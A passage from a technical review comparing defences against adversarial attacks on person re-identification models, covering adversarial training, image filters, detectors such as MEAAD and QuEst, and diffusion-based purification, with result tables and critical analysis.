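Zhou and colleagues published the most recent of these defences in November 2025. It adds four techniques to online training with the Furthest-Negative Attack.

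#### Generated images for rare identities

Zhou and colleagues even out the number of images per person by adding generated ones. They train a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps, to generate pictures of a chosen person in the training set. They then add generated pictures for anyone who has fewer images than a set threshold. If the threshold were 20 and a person had six images, they would add 14.

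When one camera's share of a person's images exceeds a second threshold, the method also generates pictures of that person in the style of the other cameras.

The balancing reduced the differences in mAP between identities, but the model still recognised some people far better than others. The average mAP per identity was 67.59%, with a standard deviation of 22.74 points.

#### Scaled perturbations and softened labels

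Iterative attacks on similar images tend to end in similar perturbations. To vary them, the method first attacks an image with a budget of 5 in eight steps, then multiplies the perturbation by γ = 1.5 and mixes the result with the clean image:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = \omega x + (1-\omega)\big(x + \gamma(\hat{x} - x)\big) = x + (1-\omega)\,\gamma\,(\hat{x}-x)$$

Here *x̂* is the attacked image and ω is a random number between 0.3 and 0.8. The final perturbation is therefore 0.3 to 1.05 times as strong as the original, and the most it can change each value is between 1.5 and 5.25 brightness levels. Most of the training images get a weaker perturbation than the attack produced, even though the tests use budgets of 8 and 10.

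The method also softens the labels, which ordinarily assign each image entirely to one person. A softened label leaves most of the weight on the right person, spreads a little over everyone else, and gives slightly more to the farthest identity, towards which the attack pulled the image. With 750 training identities and ω at 0.5, the right person gets 0.92, the farthest identity about 0.005 and each of the others about 0.0001. Zhou and colleagues argue that this teaches the model where such attacks move images and makes it less likely to overfit.

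#### A discriminator for embeddings

A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify embeddings as coming from clean or attacked images. The encoder is trained against it to make the two kinds of embedding indistinguishable. If this succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than output a probability of 0.5 for every embedding.

Success at this task alone would not make a search work, because an encoder could mix clean and attacked embeddings without keeping each person's images together. The classification and triplet losses are needed to keep them together. The discriminator's term has a weight of only 0.001 in the encoder's loss.

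#### Meta-learning within a batch

Each batch contains four images of each of 16 people, together with the attacked versions of those images. The method uses three quarters of the batch for the trial step and the remaining quarter for the second loss. Both parts come from the same training set, whereas Yang and colleagues use a virtual dataset for the second loss.

#### What each addition contributes

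Zhou and colleagues tested the four techniques separately and together. These are the mAP scores for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501, with a budget of 8 for the attack:

| Added to online training | No attack | Furthest-Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.20% | 28.38% |
| Generated images | 66.96% | 29.85% |
| Discriminator | 67.81% | 30.34% |
| Meta-learning | 68.24% | 29.48% |
| Scaled perturbations and softened labels | 68.29% | 30.98% |
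| All four | 68.50% | 31.99% |

The individual gains add up to 7.1 points, but all four techniques together gain only 3.6, so their effects seem to partly overlap. Scaling and softening alone gain 2.6 points and don't require training a diffusion model or a discriminator, so a developer with limited time should probably start with those two.

### How the defences compare

The next table shows white-box results for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501, with 16 attack steps and a budget of 8. All scores are mAP except those in the last column. The iterative attack is from Bai and colleagues.

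| Model | No attack | Furthest-Negative | Self Metric | Iterative | Rank-1, Furthest-Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.49% | 0.20% | 0.27% | 1.25% | 0.17% |
| Offline training | 76.85% | 0.30% | 0.45% | 1.41% | 0.36% |
| Online training | 69.69% | 8.57% | 22.85% | 17.97% | 18.14% |
| DAS | 69.79% | 12.70% | 32.14% | 22.33% | 24.85% |
| Zhou and colleagues' baseline | 67.20% | 28.38% | 45.38% | 33.97% | 52.26% |
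| Zhou and colleagues' full defence | 68.50% | 31.99% | 50.13% | 37.61% | 55.17% |

Zhou and colleagues ran the baseline, online training, themselves, but took the rival defences' scores from the DAS paper. The two versions of online training differ by almost 20 points under the Furthest-Negative Attack, far more than any of the named techniques adds. Something in the training set-up must account for this gap, but Zhou and colleagues do not identify it.

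Each team's gain over its own version of online training is a fairer measure. DAS gained 4.1 points, and the full defence by Zhou and colleagues gained 3.6. The table therefore does not show which method is better. A direct comparison would require training DAS with the same code and settings as the newer defence.

The newer defence's small gain is probably real, even though each score is the best of three runs. Zhou and colleagues' ResNet models also gained 1.7 to 3.6 points under the Furthest-Negative Attack on the other three datasets, with a larger network, and at every batch size they tried. But under the Self Metric Attack on MSMT17, the full defence scored slightly lower than the baseline, with 13.62% against 13.92%.

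The defence's effectiveness also depends on the network. With the full defence, APNet, which has built-in attention, had an mAP of 37.39% under the Furthest-Negative Attack. Depth made little difference, since a defended ResNet-101 had an mAP of 32.11%, almost the same as the ResNet-50.

Even the best ResNet-50 in the table ranks the wrong person first in 45% of attacked searches. That would make an automatic tracker unreliable. The effect on a search by a human operator is harder to judge because Zhou and colleagues give no rank-10 or rank-20 scores.

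### What is lost with the classifier

A re-ID system discards the classifier after training, and Zhou and colleagues argue that some of the robustness is lost as a result. Suppose, for example, that the classifier has the weight vectors (1, 0) for one person and (−1, 0) for another, and a clean image of the first person has the embedding (1, 0). An attack moves this embedding to (1, 1.5). The two class scores remain 1 and −1, so the classifier still identifies the person correctly and its loss does not change.

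The search uses distances, however, and the attacked embedding is 1.5 away from the clean one. A stranger at (0, 1) is 1.1 away from the attacked embedding and would rank first. The classifier's output did not depend on the direction in which the attack moved the embedding, so its loss did not train the encoder to resist the attack.

Zhou and colleagues looked for such an effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They trained a classifier adversarially, froze its encoder and retrained the final classification layer on clean images. This should remove any robustness stored in that layer. Accuracy under attack fell from 54.0% to 50.8% for a ResNet-18 and from 53.1% to 50.2% for a ResNet-50. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

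The result supports the argument, but the effect is modest. The model kept about 94% of its accuracy under attack when its classifier was replaced, so most of the robustness was in the encoder. The experiment replaced one classifier with another, but re-ID replaces the classifier with a ranking by distance, which may reduce that accuracy more.

A comparison on Market-1501 is closer to the real case. A re-ID model trained online with attacks on the class prediction reached 26.18% mAP under the Furthest-Negative Attack, compared with 28.38% after training with metric attacks. Under the Self Metric Attack, the figures were 36.32% and 45.38%. Class attacks are surprisingly useful for training a re-ID model, even though they are a poor way to test one. A developer who already has adversarial training for classifiers can get much of the benefit by using it, though metric attacks work better.

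### The cost in clean accuracy

Online training lowers accuracy on unattacked images, probably because small changes can easily alter some of the features that help to tell people apart, such as fine texture, and the model learns to rely on them less. The drop in accuracy varies greatly between datasets. The next table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with the full defence by Zhou and colleagues, using mAP and the Furthest-Negative Attack with a budget of 8.

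| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, defended | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, defended | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 78.49% | 68.50% | 0.20% | 31.99% | 24% |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 68.83% | 55.29% | 0.10% | 26.02% | 34% |
| MSMT17 | 48.10% | 23.38% | 0.13% | 10.58% | 70% |
| CUHK03 | 42.98% | 23.99% | 0.10% | 6.05% | 76% |

The last column estimates how many queries would have to be under attack before the defended model did better on average. If the defence costs *c* points on clean queries and gains *g* points on attacked ones, this share is

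$$p = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

On Market-1501, *c* is 9.99 and *g* is 31.79, so *p* is 24%. On MSMT17, *p* is 70%. Few operators will ever have such a large share of their queries attacked.

An average gives equal weight to every search, though. The few people who attack a system may be the ones the police most need to find, and a 10-point loss on routine searches might then be acceptable. But police also use re-ID to look for missing people, who have not altered any images, and the defended model is worse at finding them. A system could store embeddings from both models and let an operator repeat an important search with the defended one, but this would double the storage and computation.

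The stronger a model is without a defence, the more its score on clean images falls when one is added. ResNet-101 scored 86.06% on clean Market-1501 images without a defence and 70.18% with one, a loss of almost 16 points. Its lead over ResNet-50 shrank from 7.6 points to 1.7.

Training also takes longer, because every attack step requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network. On one graphics card, an epoch (one pass through the Market-1501 training set) took Zhou and colleagues 21 seconds with ordinary training, 329 with online training and 546 with their full defence. At those rates, the 120 epochs they used would take about 40 minutes, 11 hours and 18 hours. They describe their method's training time as comparable to that of online training, although it is 66% longer. Searches are no slower, because the deployed network is the same size.

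### Robustness on a new dataset

A product has to work on cameras its developers never used, and the protection weakens considerably there. Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on one dataset and tested them on another. These are the mAP scores, again with a budget of 8:

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | No attack | Furthest-Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Duke | Ordinary | 15.08% | 0.15% |
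| Market-1501 | Duke | Online training | 16.51% | 4.47% |
| Market-1501 | Duke | Full defence | 19.07% | 6.17% |
| Duke | Market-1501 | Ordinary | 25.18% | 0.31% |
| Duke | Market-1501 | Online training | 19.54% | 6.27% |
| Duke | Market-1501 | Full defence | 21.87% | 7.87% |

The full defence had an mAP of 26.02% under attack on the Duke dataset when trained there, but only 6.17% when trained on Market-1501. The model trained on Market-1501 ranked the right person first in only 12.88% of attacked searches. Much of the drop in mAP is unrelated to attacks, since clean mAP also fell from 55.29% to 19.07%. But the model also kept a smaller share of its clean mAP under attack, 32% compared with 47%, so it lost some robustness as well as accuracy.

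Adversarial training improved the Market-1501 model's accuracy on clean Duke images, perhaps because the model relied less on details peculiar to the Market-1501 cameras. Among the models trained on Duke and tested on clean Market-1501 images, both defended models did worse than the ordinary one, so a buyer can't count on this benefit.

A robustness score from a vendor's own test set is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will resist attacks at a new site. The buyer should ask for scores with and without attacks, measured on footage from cameras that weren't used in training, preferably the buyer's own.

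### Attackers without the weights

Adversarial training seems to work much better against an attacker who has to rely on transfer. Zhou and colleagues computed perturbations with a budget of 8 on six ordinary surrogates and used them against their defended ResNet-50. Its mAP on Market-1501 fell from 68.50% on clean images to 62.55% with the most damaging surrogate, a vision transformer. Plain online training did almost as well, with mAP falling from 67.20% to 60.38% at worst.

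These tests used basic metric attacks, each computed on a single ordinary model. An attacker could instead use an ensemble, a generator designed for transfer or an adversarially trained surrogate. The surrogate matters most because it is likely to rely on the same features as the defended target. Until someone tests these attacks, the 6-point loss is a lower limit on what a determined outsider could cause.

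### Independent tests

The offline defence is the only one whose central claim has clearly been tested by outside researchers, and the claim failed. Published scores for online training vary widely between teams. Yang and colleagues trained a model with the Self Metric Attack and measured 10.4% mAP under that attack on Market-1501. At the same budget, the DAS paper reports 22.85% for online training, and Zhou and colleagues report 45.38%. The models differ in their training attacks and settings, and the first test used cosine distance, so these are not repeats of one experiment. Still, the scores show that the name of a defence is a poor guide to how well a particular model resists attacks.

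As of October 2026, no outside group seems to have published a test of DAS or of the defence by Zhou and colleagues, and no newer trained defence with comparable white-box results is easy to find. Zhou and colleagues have released their code, so a re-test is practical. It should include attacks with objectives other than the one used in training, because their model was trained on the Furthest-Negative Attack, which is also the strongest attack in their tests.

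## Defences that filter, detect or augment images

Adversarial training means retraining the re-ID model with an attack on every batch. An operator who bought a finished product may be unable to do that, but can still clean up images before they reach the model or check the search results for signs of an attack. A developer who does retrain the model can also choose a method that needs less computation, such as varying the colours of the training images.

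### Rounding and smoothing pixel values

Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel value with fewer bits. With three bits instead of eight, values from 96 to 127 become 96 and values from 128 to 159 become 128. A change from 110 to 118 disappears, but a change from 120 to 128 grows from 8 to 32 because it crosses a boundary. Raising every value by 8 pushes a quarter of them over a boundary, so the average change is still 8.

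Median smoothing replaces each pixel's value with the median of that value and its neighbours' values. Suppose all nine pixels in a neighbourhood have the value 120. If an attacker raises one of them to 128, the median stays at 120, but if the attacker raises five, it becomes 128. The filter therefore removes isolated changes but keeps those that cover most of a neighbourhood.

Zhou and colleagues list results for both filters with a ResNet-50 on Market-1501. These are the mAP scores, with a budget of 8 for the attacks:

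| Filter | No attack | Furthest-Negative | Self Metric | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.49% | 0.20% | 0.27% | 1.25% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 77.46% | 0.22% | 0.31% | 1.03% |
| Median smoothing | 78.55% | 0.68% | 3.57% | 3.77% |
| Both | 77.22% | 1.33% | 6.98% | 6.31% |

The filters barely lower scores on clean images, but they don't protect the model. The scores come from the DAS paper, and Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the attacks took the filters into account. The filters fail either way, because an attack that did should do at least as much damage.

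One reason may be that re-ID perturbations reduce accuracy mainly through broad changes to the image. In *IntensPure*, Lee, Lee and colleagues split images into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and described each block with 64 components, from overall brightness to the finest detail. Rank-1 accuracy hardly changed when they copied the 58 finest components of an attacked image into the clean one. Copying the other six caused most of the loss of accuracy.

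JPEG compression also mainly discards fine detail. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* reports an average relative drop of 61.1% in accuracy across JPEG compression, random resizing and an adversarially trained model. In similar tests of their attack on several kinds of camera, Bian and colleagues measured drops of 18.1% to 41.0%. Both attacks were transferred from other models.

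### Colour variation and repeated rescaling

Gong and colleagues found that most metric attacks disturb colour, and used this finding to design both an attack and a defence. At each step, the attack copies the original image, turns a random rectangle of the copy grey, and moves the adversarial image's embedding away from the copy's. Because the copy already differs from the original, the attack doesn't need random noise to start.

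With 15 steps and a budget of 5, the colour attack cut rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 from 88.4% to 13.3%, compared with 15.7% for the Self Metric Attack. When the colour attack used the same grey rectangle at every step, accuracy also fell to 15.7%, so its small advantage came from varying the rectangle. Bai and colleagues' iterative attack cut accuracy further, to 8.1%.

The joint defence has two parts. The first changes some training images so that the model relies less on exact colours. It builds new images by choosing three channels from red, green, blue, greyscale and a sketch-like version, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ordered combinations. It changes some images completely and others only inside a random rectangle. Training does not require running an attack.

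The second part rescales each image before the model computes its embedding. It resizes the image to 110 by 50 pixels, then to 220 by 100, back to 110 by 50, and finally to the network's input size of 256 by 128. Each interpolation blends neighbouring pixels and weakens some of the perturbation.

The next table shows rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 as Gong and colleagues add the parts. The scores include re-ranking, which moves a gallery image up the list if it and the query are among each other's nearest images.

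| Model | No attack | Iterative | Self Metric | Colour attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90.2% | 13.2% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Colour training | 91.5% | 31.7% | 58.4% | 25.2% |
| Colour training and rescaling | 91.0% | 61.3% | 85.6% | 66.2% |

Without re-ranking, the full defence scored 47.1%, 79.3% and 56.5% under the three attacks. On DukeMTMC-reID, it scored 30.5%, 56.7% and 41.8%.

These figures look much better than those for adversarial training, but they come from easier tests. Gong and colleagues used a budget of 5 and did not use the Furthest-Negative Attack. Their attacks also seem to have been weak. The Self Metric Attack left their undefended model with 11.1% mAP, while Bouniot and colleagues had reduced a similar model to 2.34% with the same budget and number of steps.

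Rescaling accounts for much of the protection, but an attacker who knows about it can compute the perturbation through all the resizing steps, because interpolation has a gradient. Gong and colleagues argue that choosing the sizes at random would protect against such an attacker, but they do not test this. The attacker could average the gradient over many random sizes, much as *advPattern* averages over random changes in lighting.

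The defence raised rank-1 accuracy from 19.8% to 81.1% against perturbations from the mis-ranking generator, computed on a ResNet-50 and transferred to a DenseNet. Online adversarial training reached 67.8%. Colour training may also help models recognise people on unfamiliar cameras. A defended model trained on Market-1501 reached 42.5% rank-1 accuracy on clean Duke images, compared with 36.1% for an ordinary model. However, mAP on familiar cameras fell from 72.2% to 70.3% for Market-1501 and from 62.3% to 57.8% for Duke.

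### Comparing the results of several models

A detector tries to recognise attacked queries and leaves the re-ID model unchanged. *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that runs the same query through several re-ID models. For a clean query, the models tend to return many of the same images. A perturbation computed on one model affects the others less, so the models' results diverge.

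The detector, called MEAAD, takes the first 15 results from each model and calculates:

- the similarity between the query and each result
- the similarity between every pair of results
- the share of the other models that also return each result.

With three models, an image returned by one model gets a share of 1/2 if one of the other two also returns it. Four models produce 60 similarities to the query, 420 similarities between results and 60 shares. A small network uses these 540 numbers to classify the query as clean or attacked.

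In the main test on Market-1501, the attacker used the mis-ranking generator against AlignedReID, one of the four models in the MEAAD detector. MEAAD classified 98.5% of queries correctly. With AlignedReID alone, its accuracy was still 95.2%, because attacked queries return images that resemble neither the query nor each other. With only the other three models, its accuracy was 94.2%. On the Duke dataset, its accuracy with all four models was 95.3%.

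Wang and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but their other figures put bounds on it. Half the test queries were clean, so an overall error of 1.5% on Market-1501 means that the detector wrongly flagged at most about 3% of the clean ones. For Duke, they also report an F1 score of 95.5%, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. The F1 score and the accuracy together imply a false-alarm rate of about 7% to 9.5%. For example, a detector that caught nearly all of 100 attacked queries and wrongly flagged nine of 100 clean ones would get these scores.

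In the main tests, the attacker knew the target model's weights but not that the detector existed. Wang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks. The first was designed to make the results more consistent while still misleading the target model. It lowered the detector's accuracy by 1.3 points when the attacker knew only the target model, and by 3.5 points when the attacker knew all the models.

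The second adaptive attack tried to make every model return the same wrong person. It succeeded for only 211 of 3,368 queries, and MEAAD caught 88.6% of those, so about 24 got through. This is better evidence than most re-ID defences have. Still, the first attack only increased the similarities and agreement that the detector measures, and an attack that directly targets the detector's decision might do better.

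Later detectors score higher. In *QuEst*, Lee, Min and Yoo (2024) estimate the strength of an attack from the search results and count any estimate above zero as a detection. On Market-1501, *QuEst* reports 99.71% accuracy against the mis-ranking generator, compared with 98.50% for MEAAD. Against Yang and colleagues' universal attack, it reports 98.69%, compared with 94.02% for MEAAD.

### Why most alarms would be false

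These accuracies come from tests in which half the queries are attacked. In real use, attacks are probably rare. Suppose one query in 10,000 is attacked, and the detector catches every attack but has a 1% false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 queries, it raises one true alarm and about 100 false ones:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 1}{0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

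At the rate implied for MEAAD on Duke, there would be about 700 to 950 false alarms for each true one.

Whether false alarms matter depends on how people use the system. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an operator who runs 50 searches a day would get about one false alarm every two days, and could search again with another picture of the same person. A system that screened a million cropped images a day would raise about 10,000 false alarms at the same rate.

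For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Market-1501 has too few queries to confirm a rate that low. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on any of the 3,368 clean queries, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.09%, about nine times the required rate.

Real searches may also cause more false alarms than the test queries do. Every query in the standard tests has a correct image in the gallery. If police search for a missing person who never passed a camera, the search will return only strangers, who may resemble neither the query nor each other. MEAAD could flag those results as an attack. Tests should therefore include clean queries with no correct match.

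### Removing a perturbation with a diffusion model

Purification tries to restore a clean image instead of only raising an alarm. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise is meant to drown the perturbation, and the model fills in what a natural image would probably contain. For an image *x* with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the noisy version is

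$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

where *z* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and *a_t* falls as the number of noise steps *t* rises. If *a_t* is 0.97, the noise has a standard deviation of about 22 brightness levels, nearly three times a perturbation budget of 8.

Broad perturbations are harder to hide with noise. Averaged over a block of 8 by 8 pixels, this noise has a standard deviation of less than 3 levels, while a perturbation that raises the whole block by 8 levels still averages almost 8. More noise would hide the perturbation, but also details that distinguish one person from another. Pei argues in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* that existing purifiers damage both coarse and fine features of an image.

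Lee and colleagues designed IntensPure to limit this damage. It first estimates the attack's strength from the search results and from attributes such as clothing, which a separate network recognises. It leaves apparently clean images alone and uses more noise steps for stronger attacks. It purifies only the six broadest components of each block, and limits the change to each pixel to the estimated strength.

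The table compares rank-1 accuracy for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501. The last row uses QuEst's estimate to control DiffPure.

| Method | No attack | Metric attack, 8 | Metric attack, 16 | Mis-ranking, 8 | Mis-ranking, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.84% | 20.86% | 0.00% | 29.63% | 5.70% |
| DiffPure | 74.73% | 51.54% | 38.93% | 52.02% | 13.00% |
| IntensPure | 88.36% | 66.65% | 60.42% | 74.52% | 49.52% |
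| DiffPure with QuEst | 88.51% | 67.83% | 62.21% | 75.67% | 51.45% |

DiffPure alone lowers the score on clean images by 14 points. With QuEst, the score barely drops, and the combination slightly outperforms IntensPure in every column. Most of the improvement over plain DiffPure therefore seems to come from deciding when and how strongly to purify.

The metric attack in this comparison was weak. It left the undefended model with 20.86% rank-1 accuracy at a budget of 8, while the iterative attack in Zhou and colleagues' tests left a similar model with 1.95%. Lee and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the re-ID model but not the purifier, and they report no attack computed through both. Such a test is possible, because Nie and colleagues had already shown how to compute gradients through the whole denoising process. An attacker might not need to defeat the denoising, because IntensPure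 would leave the image unchanged if a perturbation made the estimator output a strength of zero.

IntensPure takes 64 milliseconds per image with one denoising step, compared with 366 milliseconds for DiffPure. Practical runs use many steps, so they would take longer.

### Whether these defences would notice a printed pattern

Bit-depth reduction, median smoothing and rescaling are unlikely to remove a printed pattern, because designers favour large areas of colour that survive blur and distance. A purifier would probably treat the pattern as ordinary clothing. IntensPure also limits its changes to the estimated strength of the attack, and it was trained on attacks that change a pixel by at most 16 levels, whereas a print can change one by 100 levels or more. Colour training might weaken a print that relied on colour, but Gong and colleagues did not test one.

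MEAAD is the most likely of these defences to detect a printed pattern, because it examines the search results instead of looking for small pixel changes. Wang and colleagues tested it on *advPattern*, where its accuracy was 99.6% on Market-1501 and 99.7% on Duke, but they pasted the patterns digitally onto the query images instead of printing them. Three older detectors also scored at least 98.5%, so this was an easy test. One of them looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels, which might appear in a pasted pattern but not in footage of a printed shirt.

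A real print would also appear in the gallery. *advPattern* keeps images from the same camera similar, so several models might return the same group of pictures of the wearer from one camera. MEAAD could then classify the query as clean. None of the papers on these defences reports a test with printed clothes filmed by real cameras. Such a test should include people in ordinary clothes with large prints, since flagging them would add to a detector's false alarms.
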